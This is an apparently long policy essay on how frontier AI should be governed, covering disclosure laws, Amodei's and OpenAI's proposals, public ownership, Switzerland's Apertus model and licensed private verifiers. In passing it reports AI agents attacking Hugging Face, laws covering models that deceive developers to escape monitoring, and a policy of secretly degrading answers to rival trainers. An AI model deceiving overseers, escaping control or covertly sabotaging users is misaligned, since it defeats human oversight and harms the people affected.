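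Bearing a risk doesn't usually give someone a right to decide on it. Nobody votes on whether a neighbour may drive, and a public that had to approve each new technology might have rejected some very useful ones. But public authorities do license drivers and set speed limits. Similarly, the public's claim is to a say over the rules for AI rather than a vote on each model. That claim is strongest for risks that are large, hard to escape and impossible to compensate for.

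A second objection, that AI risks cross borders while legislatures represent only their own citizens, has no full answer. A Kenyan would have no vote over an American AI agency, just as they have none over Anthropic. Other governments can regulate what companies sell on their territory, but they cannot stop a training run in California.

### Disclosure and penalties

A company that publishes its safety tests voluntarily can stop publishing them. In June 2025, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, Amodei argued that companies' incentive to be open might change as models became more powerful, and that legislation might be needed to keep them disclosing information. Customers and investors can demand information by contract, but a company can refuse to sign. A public authority with the right legal powers doesn't need the company's consent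 to question or fine it.

Legal requirements can also make disclosure worse. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment just to satisfy the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, replies that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing for show. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports both views, which are compatible. If a law requires only a document, companies can comply by producing one, so a lot depends on whether the authority can ask further questions.

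### What the law already requires

The European Union, California and New York have each imposed duties on frontier developers.

| Law | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document general-purpose models and publish a summary of their training data. For the most powerful models, also assess and reduce serious risks, maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents without undue delay | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
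| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger to life | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

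The AI Act imposes stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. Developers can follow an EU code of practice to show that they comply. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Illinois has gone further than either state by requiring outside audits.

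The American fines are tiny next to the companies' revenue. A European fine could hurt, since 3% of Anthropic's annual revenue, at its third-quarter 2026 pace, would be around $2 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But none of the three laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

The reporting duties have gaps too. As enacted, California's SB 53 treats loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Since the July breach hurt nobody, OpenAI could argue that it would not have to report a similar one. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026)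 points out that state laws also don't specify what investigation must follow after a company reports an incident, or what evidence the company must keep.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the federal government's own arrangement for reviewing models a "de facto" licensing system. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework behind it.

### Amodei's five principles

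In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to go much further than the existing state laws. ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) sets out the five elements he wants in federal legislation:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would publicly report serious incidents.
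2. **Testing and auditing.** Frontier models would undergo mandatory tests for loss of control, cyberattacks and threats to national security. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit outside assessors, who would check whether its safeguards were adequate and worked as claimed.
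4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer would wait, for example, 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. A public body could extend the wait substantially.
5. **Pacing.** The law would either cap the computing power available for AI research and development or prohibit models that reached certain capabilities without better safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option because it rewards progress on safety instead of simply slowing everyone down.

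Either government agencies or licensed private bodies would carry out the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). States could pass stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused even if they had followed the new rules.

The November proposal goes beyond what Anthropic asked for in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei was already calling for mandatory testing at the time. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its policy framework from the same month, called for a government able to "block or deter" the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The November proposal would also let the government block training and internal use, which matters because the damage models caused that summer occurred before their release.

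Some safety researchers think it would still allow too much. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says nothing in it would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so official approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Common Dreams reports both criticisms. The second applies to any system of testing models one at a time, whoever designs it. It applies less to the fourth principle, which requires a fixed wait even for a model that has passed its tests.

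### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's position has changed considerably in 2026, but its proposals remain less definite. In June it wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to evaluate the most capable models. But according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI's role was "not to approve or block deployments". Developers could also release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore concludes that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up.

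On 9 September OpenAI said that voluntary commitments were no longer adequate and asked Congress for mandatory testing standards, independent assessment and incident reporting. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes this as a reversal by a company that had resisted regulation.

In an OpenAI essay of 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose two principles. The first is to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with limits that could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

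OpenAI would measure capability partly by "perplexity", which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* explains as a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity has the advantage of being a number, but it would make a poor legal limit on its own because further training and better tools can make a model much more capable at practical tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI accepts that other tests are also needed. The larger weakness is that the essay names no law, regulator or penalty. Without these, a shared standard would leave each company in the two-company example with the same incentive to press on.

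### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar don't think slowing AI development is enough. On 23 September they unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

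The penalties are far heavier than those of any existing AI law. An individual could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution. In the two-company example, these penalties would deter both companies if they expected the government to enforce them.

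The bill's definition of superintelligence is harder to defend. According to the sponsors' summary, it includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Brockman has described GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, as the beginning of the era of AI that equals human abilities in most fields. If he is right, the ban might cover products already on sale. Either way, a court would have to decide which tasks count and which humans to compare the system with. The bill needs a much more precise definition, especially since violators could go to prison.

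### Should a regulated company design its own rules?

Karpf objects to letting AI companies shape the rules that will bind them, even if their leaders mean well. He was responding to Amodei's September essay. He thought its proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. In his view, Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

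Anthropic's lobbying gives this objection some force. In the autumn the company shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that, under the bill, the government could block a model only if it foresaw a near-term risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also override some state laws.

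Amodei's principles, published weeks later, include a broader power to block models and would let states go further. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organisation, likes many of the principles. But according to Common Dreams, he says the draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, and he doesn't believe the company's explanation that the draft's weakness was a mistake.

A company's willingness to accept a burdensome rule doesn't prove that its support is disinterested. Amodei proposes a wait several times longer than the 14 days Anthropic has chosen for itself, but a wait that binds every company equally sets the leader back much less than one it observes alone, and may even protect its lead.

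A company's self-interest doesn't prove that a rule is bad. Developers know things that legislators need to know, and critics can judge each clause by what it would do. Karpf's objection is a good reason to keep companies from writing the rules, but not to reject everything they suggest. As a test, Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

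### What the public wants

About three in four Californians said in a Carnegie Endowment survey in the spring of 2026 that the government should require testing of advanced AI models, Jefferson Public Radio reports. This result doesn't show how many of them would let an agency block a model, or would accept slower progress in return.

National opinion leaned the same way even before the incidents. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent said not far enough, and 21% said too far. The question offered a choice between two worries and named no particular rule, so it measures the direction of opinion better than its strength.

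More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The question combined two issues, so someone angry about a data centre's effect on their electricity bill could say yes without having any view on who should control frontier models.

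## The case for public ownership or a public alternative

A regulator can stop a company from releasing a model, but it doesn't share in the profits and can't make the company build something else. People who want public ownership of AI want a share of the profits, control over what gets built, or both. They have four different proposals, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

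| Proposal | Who would own it | Who would decide | What the public would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | The state would own the companies | Managers appointed by the government | Control over training and release, and all the profits or losses |
| Minority public stake | A public fund would hold a small part of each company | The company's existing directors | A share of the profits, with little or no control |
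| Publicly funded model | A state or its universities would own a model, and companies would keep theirs | A public agency or the researchers | A model that anyone can use and inspect |
| Joint international laboratory | Several states together | A council of those states | Shared research, and possibly less of a race between countries |

### Nationalisation

The two-company example shows the economic appeal of nationalisation. A state that owned both A and B would consider their combined profit, which is $20 billion if both delay, $18 billion if only one does and $16 billion if neither does. It would therefore delay both, even before counting the harm to the public, though it would still face rivals abroad.

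Buying the companies would be extremely expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI alone were worth about $2.75 trillion in November 2026, and the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. A president would also need authorization from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without it.

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build human-level AI, because no start-up could handle superintelligence or protect it from Chinese spies. The AI companies might join as contractors or as partners in a joint venture, so the government might not need to buy them. By December 2026 the government was reviewing the companies' models and collecting their voluntary pledges,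 but it was still far from running the work itself.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize AI companies. He argues that nationalisation usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies and export controls, and that in this sense it has already begun. This is a very broad use of the word, since an export control restricts a company without giving the public any ownership of it.

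### Half the shares

In June 2026, Senator Sanders introduced a bill that falls between nationalisation and a minority stake. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reports that companies with $200 million in annual AI sales would give half their stock to a public fund, which Sanders values at nearly $7 trillion. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people".

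Shareholders don't normally vote on whether to train or release a model, so board seats would matter more than shareholder votes. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*, written before the bill was published, said the government would get equal board representation. Directors who answered to a fund that owned half of every large developer would have the same reason to slow them all down as the state that owned both A and B. They would also have a reason to let the companies charge customers more, which is why competition authorities worry about common owners.

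Sanders wants the fund to pay out 5% of its value each year, or more than $1,000 per American. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, it would pay out $350 billion a year. The other shareholders would own the other half of the companies and be entitled to the same dividends, so the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year, about ten times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't yet make a profit.

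The bill has almost no chance of passing. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* adds that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites approvingly, holds no more than 10% of any public company.

### A 5% stake in OpenAI

Altman has suggested something much smaller. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was discussing a 5% government stake, then worth about $42.6 billion. At OpenAI's November valuation, it would be worth $62.5 billion. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta might give up similar stakes, though it was unclear whether they would agree.

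The plan might also need an act of Congress. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes the president as saying only "I might". If the fund covered the same companies as Sanders's bill, it would hold a tenth as many shares and, under Sanders's optimistic assumptions, could pay each American about $100 a year.

A non-voting stake would entitle the public to dividends and any rise in the share price, but it would not let the government elect a director, block a merger or delay a training run. Even voting shares would give the government little control over OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. The government's 2025 investment in the chipmaker Intel bought 9.9% of the company but no board seat.

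A small stake might still let the government challenge a company's directors in court. Shareholders with at least 2% of a public benefit corporation can sue to enforce its directors' duty to balance profit and public benefit. A fund with 5% of OpenAI's operating company would qualify on its own, unless it gave up that right as part of the deal. But courts give directors wide discretion over how to strike that balance, so the fund would probably win only in an extreme case.

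Abu Dhabi already has the kind of financial stake in AI companies that Americans are debating. Its investment company MGX has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and its Anthropic holding showed a gain of about $20 billion on the day Anthropic listed, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. However, public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders.

The US government has exercised power over both companies without such a stake. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off access to its most advanced models to comply with an export control directive, Avcioglu reports. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, Ziady notes.

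### Owner, customer and regulator

A public stake could make the government less willing to use that power. Suppose a regulator is considering delaying an OpenAI model by six months, which would cut the company's value by a fifth. The government's 5% stake would lose $12.5 billion. Equal stakes in every large developer would give officials less reason to favour one of them, but more reason to protect them all from new competitors and from rules that slow the whole industry.

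The US government already has a financial interest in AI profits, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. A 5% stake would therefore add to an existing conflict of interest. The stake might still change how officials behave, because a share price falls on the day of an unwelcome decision, while lost tax revenue shows up years later and is hard to trace to one regulator.

The government's role as a customer causes a different problem, because a military buyer may want a model with fewer restrictions than a safety regulator would accept. The Pentagon has already clashed with Anthropic over limits on military use. A 5% stake in OpenAI gives the government little reason to overpay the company, since it would get back at most $5 of every extra $100 it spent.

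The companies may see some of this as an advantage. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, among other threats. Kalash also calls a small state holding "political insurance", although he supports one if it comes with strict safeguards:

- A separate public fund holds the shares, and no ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI controls it.
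- The fund's votes are capped or suspended. It either has no board seats or gives them to independent trustees with a narrow financial mandate.
- The government gets no special power over what models say. Safety and liability rules come from general laws, which independent regulators and courts enforce.
- Public contracts stay open to competition, and the company gets no exemption from antitrust or liability law.
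- The government doesn't promise to rescue a failing company. If it provides money or computing, it negotiates protections such as a share of revenue and access to safety documents.

These rules would keep ministers from using the shares to reward friends or censor models. They would do less to restrain Congress, which would spend the fund's income, or voters who came to expect an annual cheque. They would also leave the public with almost no influence over the company. Kalash hopes that public participation will widen accountability, but a fund that is not allowed to question or overrule anyone is not a forum in Bovens's sense. Kalash's version would mainly bring in money, and a tax could raise much of that. Roll Call reports that Amodei has suggested taxing "relevant companies" to help pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers.

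### A public option

With a publicly funded model, the state would not have to regulate a company it partly owns, though it would still have to regulate its own model's competitors. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier presents public AI as a counterweight to corporate AI and compares it to public roads and the postal service. The government would fund general-purpose models and offer them to everyone, and private companies would have to match or beat their price, quality and ethical standards to keep customers.

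Schneier also wants the public to have a say in how such a model is made and used. A transparent agency would decide whether to train it on copyrighted work, who gets access when computing power is scarce, and on what terms police forces and hospitals may use it. Companies now make those decisions for their own models. A public agency would set an example for them but could not bind them, so Schneier also calls for stronger democratic institutions to govern AI as a whole.

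### Apertus

Switzerland has built a model of roughly this kind, called Apertus. The technology universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The project's researchers, rather than an elected body, make the design decisions.

The first version of Apertus came out in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained the larger of its two sizes, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, from 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 specialised chips (GPUs). They excluded pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and published the training code and data-preparation scripts so that outsiders could audit each step. By a common rule of thumb of six calculations per weight per token, training took about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the level at which EU law presumes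 systemic risk.

The project is cheap by industry standards. ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* announced 20 million Swiss francs for the whole Swiss AI Initiative, which includes Apertus, for 2025 to 2028. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* lists an initial investment of more than 10 million GPU hours. Assuming a GPU hour is worth $2.50, the money and computing total about $50 million. EPFL's *Apertus* also mentions contributions from partners such as the telecoms company Swisscom. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon, spread evenly over their remaining terms, average roughly $30 billion a year, about 600 times that $50 million total.

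Apertus has still found users. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports over four million downloads and at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino chose it to translate administrative documents, partly because its migration office handles sensitive papers in several languages. But an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

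Liip (2026), a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus 1.5 last summer in a chatbot that answers questions about the city. It put the same 20 questions to Apertus and to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Luna averaged 5.15 out of 6 and Apertus 4.70. Luna scored higher on six questions, Apertus scored higher on two, and they tied on 12. Apertus cost about four times as much per token, so Liip gave it half as much source text to work from. The two models were also tested with different search software, so the gap isn't entirely due to the models themselves. Even a closer result would have shown only that Apertus could match OpenAI's budget model at answering questions about Zurich.

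The Swiss team doesn't claim more than that. When version 1.5 came out, one of the project's leaders said that Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026).

### Whether a public model can discipline companies

Competition puts pressure on a company when its customers can go elsewhere. Ticino's translators could switch to Apertus, but a business that wants an AI agent to write complex software can't replace a frontier model with it. Apertus also did worse on price than OpenAI's budget model in Liip's test. Other developers, including Meta and Alibaba, were already releasing models that anyone could download, so companies faced some of this pressure before Switzerland spent anything on Apertus.

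Apertus may do more to influence standards. Lawmakers can point to the Swiss model if a company tells them that nobody can build a useful model while respecting website owners' wishes and documenting the data. The company can reply that these practices reduce quality. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, agrees that full openness limits the data a developer can use and affects performance. So Apertus shows that developers can build a useful model this way, but not that they can build a frontier model.

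A public model does very little to reduce catastrophic risk. Apertus could not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. A government that paid for a frontier model might add another competitor to the race. If it released the weights, it could never recall them, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that users can remove an open model's safeguards with further training. A public frontier laboratory would therefore have to keep its most dangerous models closed and give up much of the openness that makes Apertus attractive.

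Public money could support more independent research. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, proposes a "research commons" that would give scientists outside the companies access to frontier-scale computing. He concedes that it could not match the largest companies' budgets, but thinks limited resources might push researchers towards safety techniques and tests that the companies overlook. He also describes an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen Claude's answers to people who seemed to be training rival systems, which Anthropic reversed after researchers objected. A research commons could support more people who can spot such practices and don't depend on the companies for work, and a regulator could hire them.

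The size of the budget is partly a political choice. Konwinski says training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars. The US government spent $8.9 billion on Intel shares, so it could pay for an attempt, though it would have to keep paying as models improved.

### A CERN for AI

Several countries could also share the cost. Supporters of a joint laboratory point to CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, which 12 European countries founded in 1954. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. An AI laboratory on this model would give smaller countries access to research they couldn't afford alone. Scientists from every member state could examine the systems, and governments that built them together would have less reason to race each other.

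CERN can share its work freely because its research has little immediate military or commercial value. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results available. A similar AI laboratory could not safely publish a model that could take down hospital networks, and its member countries would have to trust one another with the weights. The United States and China would find that especially hard, but without both of them the laboratory could become one side's project in the AI race.

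CERN also never had to compete with private companies building larger particle accelerators. Its budget, well over a billion Swiss francs a year, is only a few per cent of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing. A laboratory of that size could do valuable safety research, but to slow the race, its member states would also have to restrict private training. They could do that by treaty without owning a laboratory.

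Current AI, an international initiative founded at the Paris AI summit in 2025, is a more modest attempt at cooperation. It is raising $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to proprietary AI, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Contributors from several countries built its first prototype in seven weeks, using Apertus as the foundation model.

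## The case for rules written with industry and checked by licensed private bodies

A government can leave frontier AI in private hands, decide how much risk is acceptable, and license private specialists to check that developers stay within the limit. Developers and specialists would work out most of the technical detail, since they know the most about it. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI alignment and the design of legal systems for AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have developed a detailed version of this idea called "regulatory markets", which they first set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Clark has a stake in the idea, because such a market would regulate his company.

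### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that legislatures and agencies are slow to turn a broad aim, such as preventing discrimination, into technical requirements for an AI system. Governments therefore tend to leave the details to industry standards bodies, which don't answer to voters, even though many of the details are moral or political choices. In 2021, for instance, the international standards body ISO published a report with statistical measures of bias in AI. Hadfield and Clark object that elsewhere in the economy, regulators, judges and juries decide what counts as discrimination, and consider much more than statistics.

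A government can get precise tests quickly if it directs the standards body. A Chinese standard requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. But Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how such rules affect the systems' quality or cost.

Their own scheme has five steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. It may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
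2. Companies and nonprofits that want to act as private regulators apply for a licence. Each must show that its methods achieve the outcome, and the government licenses several of them.
3. The law requires every developer to hire one. Developers compare the licensed regulators on cost and efficiency, and can switch.
4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients and monitors them. If the government authorises it, it can also collect fines.
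5. The government audits the results. It can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a private regulator whose methods fall short.

Hadfield and Clark apply this to the danger that a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license only companies whose tests justified "high confidence" that terrorists couldn't use the model to produce certain toxins. "High confidence" is vague, and the experts would have to define it more precisely as they saw more tests.

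The scheme could also work across borders without a treaty. Suppose one private regulator audits the data that developers use to train facial recognition systems, and another audits the systems' results. Canada might license both, while the United Arab Emirates might license only the second. A developer that hired the second regulator could then sell in both countries, and each government would still set its own limits on errors. The United States and China would not need to agree on a single standard.

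Hadfield and Clark want private regulators mainly because they expect these companies to invent better tests. They argue that a testing company can raise capital and hire engineers away from AI developers, while inventing technology is "just not what the public sector is good at". The claim about the public sector is too sweeping, since Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier models since 2023. Governments may still struggle to pay for enough of this work.

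### When competition improves the checks

A developer that can choose its regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government hold quality fixed through licensing, so that private regulators can compete only on cost. Regulators would then gain business by finding cheaper or less disruptive ways to reach the same level of safety. For this to work, the government must be able to measure results, and private regulators must believe they could lose their licences. There must also be enough developers to support several regulators, no regulator may dominate the market or collude with the others, and developers must be able to switch easily. If the government can't tell a thorough check from a superficial one, regulators can attract developers by being lenient.

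Suppose a private regulator can earn an extra $5 million by going easy on its clients, but would lose $50 million if the government caught it and revoked its licence. It has a financial reason to be honest only if the chance of getting caught is above 10%. A government agency with too few inspectors may not catch violations that often.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this risk and give two examples. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American law shielded credit rating agencies from liability for their mistakes, and no government body formally supervised them. Before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacked the money to properly oversee the safety work it had delegated. Hadfield and Clark hope that private regulators would report rivals who cheated, and point out that a government can watch five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies.

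Frontier AI, however, has only a handful of companies. If 1,000 developers were split equally among ten private regulators, each regulator would have 100 clients and could afford to lose one. With six developers and three regulators, each regulator would have two clients, and losing one would cost it half its income. The government would also hesitate to revoke a regulator's licence if only two others were left to take over its work. Hadfield and Clark themselves say that a competitive market is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a type of AI.

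Results are also harder to measure. Officials can count car crashes, but a year without an AI catastrophe is weak evidence that anyone checked the models well. They could instead test the private regulators, for example by giving each one a model with a hidden dangerous ability and seeing which ones find it. Hadfield and Clark suggest something similar for drones, with officials trying to break into systems that a private regulator oversees. To run such tests, the government would need much of the expertise that is scarce, and that scarcity was a reason for using private regulators. For frontier AI, a regulatory market could add skilled testers, but it could not replace a capable public agency.

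### California's voluntary scheme

California has adopted a weak form of the idea. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which allows the state to recognise "independent verification organisations" that assess AI systems for safety and risk. An organisation must show the state's Government Operations Agency that it has the necessary expertise, and then report each year on its methods and funding. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors.

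No developer has to hire one of these organisations. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, hiring one gives a company a modest benefit in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had an audit under the law "is relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq finds the phrase unclear but thinks courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit report could presumably also hurt a company that ignored its findings. How courts treat these audits may soon matter, because the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents.

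A voluntary scheme with such a small reward will mostly attract companies that already want outside checks. The Government Operations Agency decides which verifiers the state recognizes, and it must publish procedures for suspending and ending that recognition. Losing recognition would stop a poor verifier from using the state's name, but it would not affect a developer that had never hired a verifier.

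Nine days after signing the law, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up its implementation. The agency must now publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027, about a year earlier than planned, and complete key work on the auditor register by 1 December, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. In the order, Newsom also asked for advice on whether to make audits compulsory, and on several ideas from SB 1047, a tougher bill that he had vetoed in 2024. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to public alarm, after the summer's incidents, about what AI might do.

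### What California's experts recommended

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on it. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names the others as Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

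The report proposes making the voluntary scheme compulsory for major frontier developers. The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed verifiers would turn these standards into tests and assess developers throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that verifiers would give the state their unredacted findings. This would strengthen the state as a forum in Bovens's sense, because a company could no longer decide which parts of an assessment officials saw.

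The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or technical skill. The report also suggests that California consider having officials assign verifiers to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would remove the developer's choice, which is central to Hadfield and Clark's original model. Assigning verifiers makes sense in an industry with so few companies, because a verifier wouldn't lose half its income for failing a client. But verifiers would have less reason to cut costs or invent better tests, unless the state gave more work to the ones that performed best.

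Officials could also order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence that a model posed an imminent threat of catastrophe or a serious risk of escaping human control. The developer could challenge the order in court, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The state would have to use the mildest measure that removed the danger, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. Other recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, let the state limit the use of AI to design AI, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

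None of this is binding. The Legislature would have to pass it, and members could introduce new bills from 7 December.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal version on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its full name as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest set of AI rules yet at the federal level.

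The July version of the bill regulates developers according to their size. A large developer would publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, and an independent auditor would check each year whether the company followed it. A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough, including for models the company used only internally. The verifier's check matters more because a company can fully comply with a framework that is too weak.

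Under the bill, a developer is "very large" if it has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. The article warns that the bill could harm competition, more through a shortage of verifiers than through the thresholds. If only three firms were qualified and every appointment took nine months, the delay could do as much damage as a ban. The bill makes some provision for this by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine the market for verifiers every year.

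The Department of Commerce would license the verifiers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, welcomes the government's power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". But Fathom wants officials to have more ways to make developers fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, thinks private audits are not enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

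| | SB 813 | California's November recommendations | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in early December 2026** | Law | Advice to the governor | Bill before Congress |
| **Who must hire a verifier** | Nobody | Major frontier developers | Very large developers |
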